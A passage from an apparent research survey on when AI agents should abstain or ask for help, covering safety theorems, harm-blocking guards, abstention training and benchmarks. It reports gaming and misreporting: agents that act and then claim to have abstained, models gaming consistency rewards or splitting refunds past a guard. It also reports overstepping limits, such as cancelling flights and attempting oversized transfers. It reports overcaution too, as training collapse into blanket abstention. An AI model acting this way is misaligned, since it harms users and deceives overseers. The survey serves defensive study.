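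The main safety theorem covers events that have never happened before, even if nobody has thought to describe them. For any such event, such as deleting the order records, one of the agent's models matches the real world until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No evidence available before the event can distinguish this model from the true one, so its probability stays a fixed fraction of the true model's. If β is high enough, the model stays in the set the agent uses to calculate worst-case values, and any plan that deletes the records has a worst-case value of zero. The agent will then pick another plan or ask for help.

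The chance that the agent ever causes the event for the first time without the mentor is at most (1 − β) divided by the initial probability of that pessimistic model. If that initial probability is 0.1% and the shop wants a limit of 5%, β must be at least 99.995%. The theorem doesn't cover events that already have a precedent, such as an ordinary wrong refund.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of asking goes to zero, but they give no rate. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) cites a later result for a pessimistic imitator. The cubes of its asking probabilities have a finite sum, so the expected number of questions in T steps grows no faster than about T^(2/3). The paper proposes using such an imitator to restrain reinforcement learning, under the principle "Don't do anything I might never do".

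Kosoy's agent keeps a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor. It takes an action only if, under every remaining hypothesis, the advisor might take it too. Otherwise it delegates the step to the advisor. The agent can learn to do better than the advisor if the advisor never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of taking the best action in each state. But the upper limits on regret and delegation grow quickly with the number of hypotheses. With 1,000 hypotheses and a horizon of about a million steps, the two main factors in the delegation limit multiply to a million, so the agent could delegate every step without exceeding the limit.

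All these theorems require the true environment to be among the hypotheses, and Cohen and Hutter's agent also needs far too much computation to run in general. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) takes a more practical approach, training agents to detect irreversible states, such as when a robot arm has pushed an object off a table. The method aims to replace constant monitoring with occasional requests for help.

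### Blocking an action when a cautious estimate is too high

A guard can use the same kind of pessimism without choosing the agent's plans. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares this to consulting a committee in which one unknown member has the right theory. The highest harm estimate on the committee is always at least as high as the right member's, whereas the average may be too low.

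To exclude absurd theories, the guard ranks theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all likelier theories. It blocks the action if the probability of harm under any of the remaining theories is above a threshold.

| Theory | Probability | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | 70% | 1% |
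| Wrong account | 25% | 4% |
| Organised fraud | 5% | 60% |

The average chance of harm is 4.7%, so a guard that compares the average with a 5% threshold allows the payment. With α at 10%, the cautious guard drops the fraud theory, estimates the chance of harm at 4%, and also allows the payment. With α at 4%, it keeps the fraud theory and blocks the payment.

By the theorem, if α is less than δ times the initial probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the guard never underestimates the harm, at any step or for any proposed action. This holds even if the data are not independent draws. For example, if δ is 5% and the true theory had an initial probability of 10%, α must be below 0.5%. A shop doesn't know which theory is true, so it can't be sure it has chosen a small enough α.

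Bengio and colleagues tested the guard on a simulated agent that chose among ten actions for up to 25 steps. Any reward above a set level caused an explosion that ended the episode. With a small α, the guard rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little reward. Explosions were frequent when α was close to 1, because the guard rarely rejected anything.

Some rules can't be fully enforced without over-caution. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a language model that can produce any finite text, a computable guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if an algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. A guard can check a $200 refund limit exactly, but no algorithm can decide, for every program an agent might write, whether it would ever delete an order. A guard that blocks all the dangerous programs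 must therefore also block infinitely many harmless ones, although the proof doesn't show how often this would matter in practice.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes using a "Scientist AI", which predicts but has no goals of its own, to guard other systems. It would raise a warning if the estimated harm passed a threshold or if harm was plausible under any reasonable reading of the safety rules. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version that compares the risk of answering with the risk of abstaining, which matters when stopping is itself dangerous. It withholds an answer when the log-odds of harm from answering exceed those from abstaining by more than a set limit. With a limit of 1 and a 2% risk from answering, the guard would allow the answer if abstaining had a 1% risk (a difference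 of 0.7) but block it if abstaining had a 0.01% risk (a difference of 5.3).

The theorem in this newer work limits the chance that training produces a predictor that hides danger in a coordinated way. It doesn't cover unintended mistakes, planted instructions or agents built on top of the predictor. One of its main assumptions is that training doesn't greatly favour dangerous predictors. Bengio and colleagues argue for this assumption but don't prove it. They also specify what the system for preparing the training data must do, but don't supply a finished algorithm.

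### Do language-model agents meet the assumptions?

The refund agent has a mentor, since it can hand tickets to staff. But low regret means only that the agent is nearly as safe as the staff. If staff make an irreparable mistake on one request in 1,000, they have only a 37% chance of handling 1,000 requests without one. The proofs by Plaut and colleagues also assume the mentor follows a fixed policy, but two employees may decide the same claim differently. The mentor also has to see the same situation as the agent. If staff see only the agent's summary of a ticket, they may approve a payment they would have refused after reading the whole ticket.

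It also matters whether staff decide what to do or only approve the agent's plan. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor may fail to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions, even one the mentor would never have carried out.

Similarity is the hardest assumption to meet. "Refund $50" and "refund $500" look alike as text but carry different risks, and a fraudster can word a false claim to resemble an honest one. Plaut and colleagues require the agent to measure distances perfectly, though it doesn't need to know the right features. They compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has. Adding features can separate cases that only look alike, but it also increases the number of questions. Numerical representations of text often have hundreds of dimensions, at which point the formulas allow the agent to ask almost every time. Starting with past decisions by staff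 might reduce the number of questions, but Plaut and colleagues leave this to future work.

The policy class can be small if the agent's decision is simple. A class of 365 possible deadlines, in whole days, has a Littlestone dimension of at most 8. A class that covers everything staff might do with a free-text ticket would be more like a large neural network, whose VC dimension is finite but very large. The limits grow in proportion to this dimension, so they would be useless for any realistic number of tickets. The algorithm would also have to keep a weight for each of an astronomical number of policies. Customers can also break the smoothness assumption by repeatedly sending the same unusual request.

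Finally, the theorems describe an agent that always follows the rule. A language model told to ask about unfamiliar cases may not do so, and some agents in *AgentAbstain* acted and then reported that they had abstained. The shop can enforce the rule with a guard on every tool that moves money or deletes data. The guard should take the amount, account and delivery date from the shop's own records, because an agent that supplied them could make an unfamiliar case look familiar. Bengio and colleagues similarly warn that an agent might learn to find loopholes in the risk estimate. The guard must also count the agent's earlier actions on the ticket, or the agent could split an unfamiliar refund into smaller, familiar ones.

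## Training a model to abstain

A guard would need to block a better-trained refund agent less often, and the agent would send fewer requests to staff. But training produces whatever behaviour is rewarded, and most tests of language models reward guessing.

### Why guessing pays

Suppose the agent gets 1 point for a right decision and 0 for either a wrong decision or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, so even an unlikely guess beats abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that this kind of scoring is why models still state falsehoods confidently after training. Of the ten popular benchmarks it examines, nine grade answers only as right or wrong and give nothing for abstaining.

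*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, gives an example. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

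The classic remedy is to subtract c points for each error. If an answer has a chance p of being right, giving it is worth p − c(1 − p) on average. This is above zero only when

p > c / (1 + c)

A penalty of 3 gives a threshold of 75%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. (The 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.) The table shows the average score for answering, compared with 0 for abstaining.

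| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

This is Chow's rule expressed as a reward. In the earlier example, a wrong refund decision costs $40 and a handover costs $4. Compared with a handover, a right decision saves $4 and a wrong one costs an extra $36, so the matching penalty is 36/4 = 9.

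A reward threshold does not guarantee a maximum error rate. If the agent's confidence were accurate, each decision above a 90% threshold would have less than a 10% chance of being wrong, so selective risk would stay below 10%. An overconfident agent's selective risk could exceed 10% by any amount.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. But training with a reward that favours abstaining in the right cases doesn't ensure that the model will learn to do so.

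### Fine-tuning on "I don't know"

Early methods, from 2023 and 2024, taught models to abstain by including refusals in their training examples. In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-2-7b-chat each trivia question ten times. If all ten answers were right, they paired the question with one of those answers. Otherwise they paired it with a fixed sentence saying that the question was beyond the model's knowledge. After training, the model either answered correctly or declined a question it didn't know on up to 79% of test questions.

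Fine-tuning also made the model decline questions it could answer. The strict labels probably contributed. A model that gets a question right 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of getting it right ten times in a row, so about two thirds of such questions would become "I don't know" examples. Further training on pairs of better and worse responses reduced the excess caution.

R-Tuning, another method from this period, trains the model to follow each answer with "I am sure" or "I am unsure". Both methods take their labels from the model as it was before training, so the labels can become wrong as the model learns.

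### Separate rewards for right, wrong and abstaining

Reinforcement learning avoids stale labels by scoring the responses the model gives during training. TruthRL, a method from 2026, gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. The model writes several responses to each question, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. With these scores, the model should learn to answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right.

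Changing the reward for abstaining to r should move that threshold to (1 + r)/2. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, trained separate models with three values of r. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B answered on three sets of factual questions.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold it should produce | Natural Questions | PopQA | TriviaQA |
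|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 51.7% | 19.5% | 73.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 50.6% | 19.7% | 72.7% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 47.0% | 23.2% | 72.7% |

Across three models and three sets of questions, switching among the three rewards changed the answer rate by less than five percentage points in eight of nine cases. On PopQA, the rate rose when it should have fallen. Elsewhere, a much smaller change, raising r from −1 to −0.9, made the answer rate drop abruptly from nearly 100%, although it should move the threshold only from 0% to 5%. A shop therefore can't rely on the reward to set how cautious its agent will be.

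### How training can end in blanket abstention

These rewards can also teach a model to abstain on everything. Suppose the refund agent is right on 70% of requests and the penalty for a wrong decision is 9. Deciding every request would then earn 0.7 − 2.7 = −2 points on average. Ideally, the agent would learn to decide only the requests where it is at least 90% sure. But abstaining more often on all requests, easy and hard, also raises the average reward.

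Training usually includes a KL penalty, which discourages the model from straying far from its original behaviour. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, prove that this penalty can fail to stop a model from drifting towards abstaining almost every time. If the model answers with probability p, the gradients from the reward and the KL penalty both contain the factor p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 at an answer rate of 50%, but only about 0.01 at 1% and 0.001 at 0.1%. A model that has nearly stopped answering therefore gets almost no training signal to start again. Its average reward still rises from −2 towards 0, so the training curve appears to show improvement.

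The proof needs three conditions:

- answering everything loses points on average
- one shared, bounded signal controls abstention across different questions
- abstaining is an action that the model can choose during training

Without the shared signal, the decision for each question would settle close to the correct one. The proof doesn't cover an ordinary language model, which uses the same weights to decide whether to answer and to generate the answer.

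The experiments suggest that this kind of training can still cause blanket abstention there, but doesn't always. Within ten training steps, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions it could still solve. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the answer rate eventually recovered. Zhang and colleagues' models never stopped answering entirely, even where the first condition held. By their figures, Qwen2.5-7B could initially answer only about 20% of PopQA questions correctly, so answering everything would have lost points under TruthRL's rewards. After training, it still answered about 20% of the questions.

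Rescaling rewards, a common step in reinforcement learning, can also erase the chosen penalty for wrong answers. Many methods subtract the group's average reward from each reward and divide the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four of five responses abstain, each with a reward of 0, and the fifth answers. If the answer is right, its reward of 1 becomes +2. If it is wrong, its reward of −9 becomes −2. The penalty of 9 then has the same effect as a penalty of 1, and training favours any answer with more than a 50% chance of being right, instead of 90%. This happens when answers are so rare that a group seldom contains more than one.

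### Rewarding accurate confidence

Che and colleagues propose taking abstention out of training altogether. The model always answers and also reports a confidence c, which earns a Brier score:

1 − (Y − c)²

Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the refund agent is right 70% of the time, reporting 70% earns it 0.79 on average, while reporting 50% earns 0.75 and reporting 95% earns 0.73. The agent does best by reporting its true chance of being right. It also needs a separate reward for right answers, because otherwise it could get a perfect Brier score by deliberately answering wrong and reporting 0%.

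The model reports a confidence every time, so the signal doesn't weaken as the model becomes more cautious. The shop applies the threshold after training and can change it without retraining. In Che and colleagues' experiments on language models, this approach raised the answer rate, accuracy and calibration together.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Know More, Know Clearer*, measure confidence by the model's word-by-word probabilities instead of a number the model states. Their training concentrates these probabilities when a response is right and spreads them out when it is wrong. They tested it on two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, with 11 sets of questions. They report higher accuracy than earlier methods and a closer link between confidence and accuracy.

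Unlike the Brier score, this signal doesn't train the model's confidence to match its true chance of being right. If the model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, about 70% of its responses push its confidence up and the rest push it down, so on balance training keeps making it more certain. The resulting confidence may rank answers well, but a shop would still have to calibrate a threshold on it.

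*KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) trains a model without labels. The model generates tasks that it classifies as feasible or infeasible for itself, then judges each task's feasibility eight times. The reward is the share of judgments that agree with the majority. On a test of whether its later judgments matched its initial classifications, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 33.6% to 43.1%. On questions from outside sources, some unanswerable, its F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) rose from 56.1 to 63.1. The paper's headline gains of 28% and 12% are relative to these starting values.

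Agreement is a weak signal, since a model can be consistently wrong. Kale and Dhami also found that the models learned to invent very simple or very complicated tasks with phrases that made agreement more likely, so the researchers added filters to remove such tasks.

### Learning when to ask

A reward for abstaining doesn't teach an agent to ask useful questions. The grading instructions that Zhang and colleagues used count "I need more context" as an abstention, just like "I don't know", so a model gets no extra reward for asking a question that would solve the problem.

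A model can learn this only if the reward includes what happens after it asks the question. Suppose an error loses 3 points, handing over scores 0, and each question to a customer loses 0.25 points.

| Situation | Chance of being right now | Chance after asking | Decide now | Ask, then decide | Hand over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name matches two accounts | 50% | 95% | −1.00 | 0.55 | 0 |
| One account, slightly unclear request | 90% | 95% | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0 |

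The agent should ask in the first case and decide in the second. To learn the difference, it would need a real or simulated customer who replies. It would also need a reward based on how the ticket ends, because a reward given when it asks can't depend on whether the question helped.

### An external threshold against trained abstention

A model trained to abstain usually makes fewer errors than it did before that training, but some of the improvement can come from better answers rather than better decisions about when to abstain. Zhang and colleagues separate the two effects by comparing methods at the same answer rate. The table applies their figures for Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA to 1,000 questions. The external threshold uses entropy over meanings as its confidence score.

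| | Original model with external threshold | TruthRL |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the original model would get wrong | 398 | 398 |
| Questions withheld | 273 | 273 |
| Original errors among those withheld | 237 | 235 |
| Further errors removed by better answers, net | 0 | 45 |
| Errors left among 727 answers | 161 | 118 |
| Selective risk | 22.1% | 16.2% |

TruthRL was no better than the external threshold at choosing which questions to withhold, so its whole advantage came from answering better. Averages over all nine combinations of model and question set show the same pattern, with the original model wrong on 84.3% of the questions TruthRL withheld and 84.6% of those the external threshold withheld.

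Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models only to answer correctly, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. They then fitted a classifier on the models' activations and used its output as the confidence score for an external threshold. The table shows average selective risk, and each row compares three systems at the answer rates of the method named on the left. UCPO is a reinforcement learning variant that adjusts the value of abstaining during training to prevent collapse.

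| Method | Trained abstention | Original model with external threshold | Accuracy-trained model with external threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 28.98% | 24.77% | 20.86% |
| TruthRL, average of three rewards | 27.45% | 31.37% | 25.96% |
| UCPO | 31.96% | 26.14% | 22.55% |

The accuracy-trained models had a selective risk 8.1 percentage points below R-Tuning's, 1.5 below TruthRL's and 9.4 below UCPO's. R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than even the original models with a threshold.

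The external threshold's lead over TruthRL is less secure. The threshold did better in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its average lead came entirely from Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Its selective risk was 5.05 points lower than TruthRL's on that model and 0.30 points higher on average on the other two. All three models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and answered factual questions from memory, so the results may not apply to agents.

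The external threshold also lets one model serve both a shop that wants to automate 80% of requests and another that wants 40%. A shop could add a threshold to a model trained with TruthRL too, but that could only lower the answer rate, because the model produces no answer to the questions it declines.

Accuracy training raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points, but it often made the model's own confidence signals worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, especially in Llama-3.1-8B. Refitting the classifier on the trained model's activations largely avoided this loss.

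### What happens inside the model

An external classifier can do well because models often contain signs that a question is unanswerable even when they answer it. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before each model wrote its first word, they compared its scores for the most likely word to begin an answer and the most likely word to begin an abstention. The difference matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

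This difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it still favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable ones. That rate ranged from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

To find the parts of the model responsible for whether it answers or abstains, Nguyen and colleagues put an adjustable gate on each attention head and each MLP sublayer, the two kinds of component that make up a layer. They trained the gates to favour answering on answerable questions and abstaining on the rest. They then added pressure to open every gate in one run and to close every gate in another. The components that matter are those whose gates resisted this pressure, a median of 5.2% of all components.

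In these components, the push to answer builds up in earlier layers, and the push to abstain comes later and is often too weak to reverse it. Even when Nguyen and colleagues amplified the later components a thousandfold, the models answered nearly as many unanswerable questions as before.

Reading the components' activations worked better. A small classifier trained on them chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own preference did, and made 2.5 times fewer unnecessary abstentions. It also improved decisions on benchmarks it had not been trained on, and the approach worked on models of 27 to 35 billion parameters. These results concern questions that have no answer or lack the necessary information, so they don't show that the same components can be used to detect when a model is wrong about an answerable question.

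### Can a model obey a stated threshold?

Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the penalty for errors and the confidence threshold in the question, for example "answer only if you are more than 75% confident". A model that follows such instructions could be cautious with refunds and still guess freely in a quiz. They call this ability behavioural calibration, and testers can check it by comparing accuracy and error rates at several thresholds.

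Their 2026 paper tests four leading models from late 2025 on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, with stated thresholds of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%. All four models abstained more often as the threshold rose. But at 75% and 90%, every model's average score was below zero, so each would have scored higher by never answering.

A negative score also means that more than a quarter of the model's answers were wrong if the penalty was 3, or more than a tenth if it was 9. A model that had obeyed the thresholds would have stayed within both limits.

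Stating the penalty helped every model when the penalty was 1. The table shows average scores. The last column adds a check in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges its two answers inconsistent.

| Model | Penalty not stated | Penalty stated | Stated, with consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
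| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The same check lowered every model's score on ordinary accuracy, where models don't know how they will be graded. GPT-5's score, for example, fell from 0.49 to 0.42. A developer who chose methods by accuracy would therefore reject a check that made the model more reliable.

A model can also be trained to follow a level of strictness stated in the prompt. Cheng and colleagues did this by combining examples labelled at ten levels, so that one model could be bold or cautious on request. Such a model learns to associate a number with a style of answering, but nothing guarantees that its error rate will match the number.

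If customers or staff need a choice of error limits, the shop can offer a few fixed levels and calibrate an external threshold for each. This would limit the average error rate among the decisions made at each level. It would not ensure that any particular decision has at least a 90% chance of being right, which the instruction literally requires.

### Does trained caution carry over to new situations?

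Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model for each set of questions and tested it on questions from the same set, so they did not measure transfer. Cheng and colleagues found that their model also did well on other sets of questions, but those too had short factual answers. Xu and colleagues argue that models may overfit to the benchmarks that reward abstention because there are so few. They prefer to leave the model unchanged and calibrate a threshold afterwards.

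Work on a related kind of training suggests that the choice of examples matters. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, tried to reduce misbehaviour in older Claude models. Training on cases like those in a test improved scores on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, although the two tasks are quite different. Training on documents about the principles Claude should follow, and on stories about AIs that behave well, also helped.

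This suggests that a refund agent trained on a thousand examples of stopping when two accounts match might learn to stop only in that situation. Examples that explain why it shouldn't pay without authority might also teach it to stop when an approval is missing or when no tool can issue the credit. But the experiments concerned misbehaviour, and a model that understands why it should stop still has to notice that it doesn't know something.

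### Train, freeze, calibrate

A shop can get the benefits of training and still have a proved limit if it does things in the right order.

1. Train the agent to make right decisions and, if possible, to report accurate confidence.
2. Freeze everything that affects its decisions, including the weights, prompt, tools and sampling settings.
3. Fit the confidence score on labelled cases that played no part in training, then freeze the score as well.
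4. Set the threshold and certify the error rate on further labelled cases.
5. Put the threshold in a guard outside the model.

Xu and colleagues' proof shows why the second and third steps matter. It starts with past and new questions that are exchangeable. The same fixed model answers each one, and the same fixed rule scores it. The resulting pairs of confidence score and correctness are then exchangeable too, so the past pairs can stand in for the new one. If the model changes after calibration, the past pairs come from one model and the new pair from another, and the argument fails. (Their proof assumes a deterministic model, but a model that picks words at random also works if each case gets its own independent draw under the same settings.)

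An update can raise selective risk above the bound even if it makes the agent more accurate overall. In the earlier example, 300 of 2,000 calibration requests reached the threshold of 0.9 and three of those decisions were wrong, which gave a bound of about 2.6%. Suppose an update reduces the agent's overall error rate from 20% to 15% but also makes it more confident, so that 900 of 2,000 requests reach 0.9 and 45 of those decisions are wrong. Selective risk is now 5%, although neither the threshold nor the mix of requests has changed.

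Recalibrating does not always require new labels. The existing labels record the right decision for each request, so they remain valid until the shop's policy changes. The shop can run the new agent on the old requests, compute new scores and set a new threshold, provided the old requests still resemble current ones.

The shop has to be careful about reusing cases. If developers study the agent's mistakes on them to improve the next version, those cases become training data and the shop needs new ones. Picking the best of several versions requires the same correction as picking the best of several thresholds. An agent that saves notes from each ticket and consults them later also changes between updates, so the shop would have to freeze the notes or calibrate on whole sequences of tickets.

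### Letting a trained policy choose the risk level

Standard conformal prediction uses one risk level for every input. *CAP* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a policy that picks the level for each input, and so chooses between a single answer, a set of answers and abstention. In experiments, the system met its 90% coverage target. It also improved the detection of false answers by up to 22.2%, measured by AUROC, and cut calibration error by more than 70% compared with fixed levels.

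The usual conformal guarantee doesn't carry over automatically, because each risk level is an average over all inputs and the policy applies it only to the inputs it selects. For example, half of a shop's requests might be easy and half hard, with these chances that the prediction set misses the right answer:

| Risk level | Easy requests | Hard requests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 10% | 5% |
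| 20% | 5% | 35% | 20% |

A policy that uses the 5% level for easy requests and the 20% level for hard ones has a miss rate of 17.5%, which is half of the 0% rate on easy requests plus half of the 35% rate on hard ones. Averaging the two levels would suggest only 12.5%.

Tayebati and colleagues therefore guarantee that the coverage they observe for the learned policy is a reliable estimate of its true coverage. The shop can check a policy similarly, by freezing it and counting its misses on fresh cases. If it finds 80 misses in 1,000 independent cases, it can use the binomial bound to claim with 95% confidence that the policy misses at most about 9.6% of the time. Training the policy further would void that claim, even if the language model behind it stayed the same.

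## Testing whether agents stop when they should

Whatever training or instructions an agent has had, its owner still needs to test whether it stops when it should. Counting how often it declines tasks it shouldn't complete isn't enough, because an agent that declined every task would get a perfect score.

Some tests of question answering have the same weakness. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) tested 14 models on 3,000 questions with extended reasoning switched off. The questions concerned invented things, events after the model's training data ended, very obscure facts, and details missing from a supplied document. Overall scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.81 out of 1, although the models were nearly perfect at finding facts that a document did contain. Two parts of the score are the share of responses that decline or hedge and the share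 that avoid a flat false statement. A model that declined every question would get 1 on both, while a correct, confident answer about an obscure fact lowers the share that decline or hedge.

*AbstentionBench* tested models on about 35,000 unanswerable questions and found that fine-tuning them for reasoning lowered their abstention by 24% on average, even in maths and science, where that training is concentrated. This is a reason to test abstention separately from ability.

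### Pairs of tasks that differ in one detail

*AgentAbstain*, from July 2026, tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in a single detail, and the agent should complete one and abstain from the other. In one pair, for example, one task is to find the boarding pass for a particular booking code and save the ticket. The other leaves out the code, and the inbox contains several boarding passes.

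An agent passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so an agent that always acts or always declines scores zero. An agent that ignores the task and acts at random with probability p passes p(1 − p) of the pairs, which is at most 25%.

The tasks run in 42 simulated environments, such as email, shop orders and flight bookings. Language models wrote and checked the tasks. Three of the researchers then reviewed a sample of 100 pairs and rated 94% to 98% as well designed. The table lists the eight reasons to abstain and the average share of pairs that the 17 tested models passed for each.

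| Reason to abstain | Example | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing detail | Send "the patient's record" without saying which patient | 51% |
| Ambiguous action | "Clean up" an inbox, which could mean archive, delete or unsubscribe | 39% |
| Contradictory request | Find a nonstop flight with at least one stop | 33% |
| High stakes without justification | Permanently delete everything in the documents folder | 36% |
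| No suitable tool | The only tool that can check eligibility is missing | 67% |
| Tool failure | A search tool returns only errors and has no substitute | 56% |
| Conflicting evidence | The user says a meeting is at 2 pm, the calendar says 3 pm | 28% |
| Risk found along the way | Files in a temporary folder carry a "do not delete" tag | 55% |

The agent can spot the first five from the request or the list of tools. The last three appear only in the results of tool calls.

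### Checking what the agent did and what it said

In 131 of the pairs, the user wants the agent to take an action that changes something, such as sending an email. A program searches the log of tool calls for the commit actions that matter in that task. The agent should have taken all of them if it was supposed to act and none if it was supposed to abstain.

GPT-5.4 then judges the agent's final message without seeing the log. Asking for a missing detail counts as abstaining, as does completing the safe part of a task while withholding the dangerous part. A warning after the action doesn't count. The agent passes only if the log and the message are both right. The other 132 pairs involve only requests for information, so the result depends only on GPT-5.4's judgment.

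The judge's instructions include whether the agent was supposed to act or abstain, which could bias its verdicts. But the judge disagreed with the majority of three human raters on only four of 200 messages, each time counting the message as an abstention when the majority did not.

### Results for 17 models

The newest models in the test included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the most pairs (59.5%), effectively tied with Claude Opus 4.7 (59.4%). GPT-4o, the oldest model tested, passed the fewest (33.0%). On average, the models were right on 80.6% of tasks where they should have acted and 59.1% of tasks where they should have abstained.

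The two leaders made different kinds of errors.

| Model | Right when it should act | Right when it should abstain | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |

Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at abstaining than at acting.

Whether a model completed one task in a pair barely predicted whether it would abstain from the other, with an average correlation of −0.10. If the two abilities were independent, a model with the average accuracies would pass both tasks in about 48% of pairs (0.806 × 0.591), and the actual average was 45.7%. Making agents better at completing tasks therefore can't be relied on to make them better at stopping.

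The models were also no more careful when an action would change something. They abstained correctly on 58.5% of such tasks and on 61.8% of tasks that asked only for information. The pass rule is stricter for tasks that involve a change, but the judge found abstentions in almost the same share of messages for both kinds, 63% and 62%.

For the three reasons to stop that appear only during a run, the researchers found the point where each agent could first have seen the warning.

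| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Abstained correctly | 62.6% |
| Received the warning and went ahead | 27.6% |
| Never reached the warning | 8.6% |
| Acted before the warning was visible | 1.2% |

In 74% of the failures, the warning had already appeared in a tool result, but the model hadn't necessarily understood it. In one task, location records placed a user who was on foot at two points about 7 km apart within ten minutes, and none of the models that annotators examined detected the problem. In another, GPT-5.4 described a file as confidential and under embargo, then analysed its contents anyway. Better detection of warnings might help with failures like the first, but not the second.

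An agent can also stop too late to be useful. *Agentic Abstention* (Luo, Wen and Wang) distinguishes agents that stop as soon as a task is clearly impossible from those that stop after unnecessary tool calls and those that never stop. In *AgentAbstain*, agents that abstained correctly did so fairly quickly, after an average of 0.5 to 2.7 further tool calls, depending on the model.

### Abstaining after the act

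In one task, the user wanted to cancel a flight and book another, but the requirements for the new flight contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the existing flight before reporting the contradiction, leaving the user with no flight. The contradiction was in the request, so the models could have detected it before calling any tool.

The judge could mistake such a run for a correct abstention, because the agent ends by saying that it can't continue and asking what to do. The tool log shows that it had already cancelled the flight. *AgentAbstain* calls this "post-hoc abstention" and found it in 2.6% of all runs in which the agent should have abstained. Some models did it more often. On tasks that involved changing something, GPT-5.1 did it in 10.1% of the runs in which it should have abstained, and GPT-5.2 in 8.6%.

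The opposite mismatch was more common. In 17.8% of runs, the agent withheld the action but didn't tell the user that anything was wrong. The benchmark counts these runs as failures because the user doesn't know that the task needs attention. A shop that cares mainly about preventing wrong payments might count them as successes. Doing so would raise the best paired score to 74.7%, and Kimi K2.5, which often stopped without explanation, would go from 33.5% to 57.6%.

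The log also shows attempts that fail for unrelated reasons. Three models tried to transfer $5 million from a personal bank account that held $4,825. The bank's simulated software rejected the transfer, so a test that checked only the final balance would have missed the models' lack of caution.

### What an option to quit changes

Agents may keep going partly because nobody has told them they can stop. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 12 models with 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model simulates the tools. The requests are well meant but omit important information. For example, a user might ask a smart lock to admit "Alice Smith" for a delivery without saying which Alice Smith.

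They compared three prompts:

- the standard prompt, which doesn't mention quitting
- the same prompt with a statement that the agent may quit at any time
- the same prompt with an order to quit if the agent can't rule out harm or needs more information to act safely

Another language model, Qwen3-32B, rated safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. On average, offering the option to quit raised safety by 0.17 points. The order to quit raised it by 0.40 points, from about 0.78 to 1.18, and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The effects differed greatly between models.

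| Model | Safety, standard prompt | Safety, ordered to quit | Helpfulness, standard prompt | Helpfulness, ordered to quit | Share of tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
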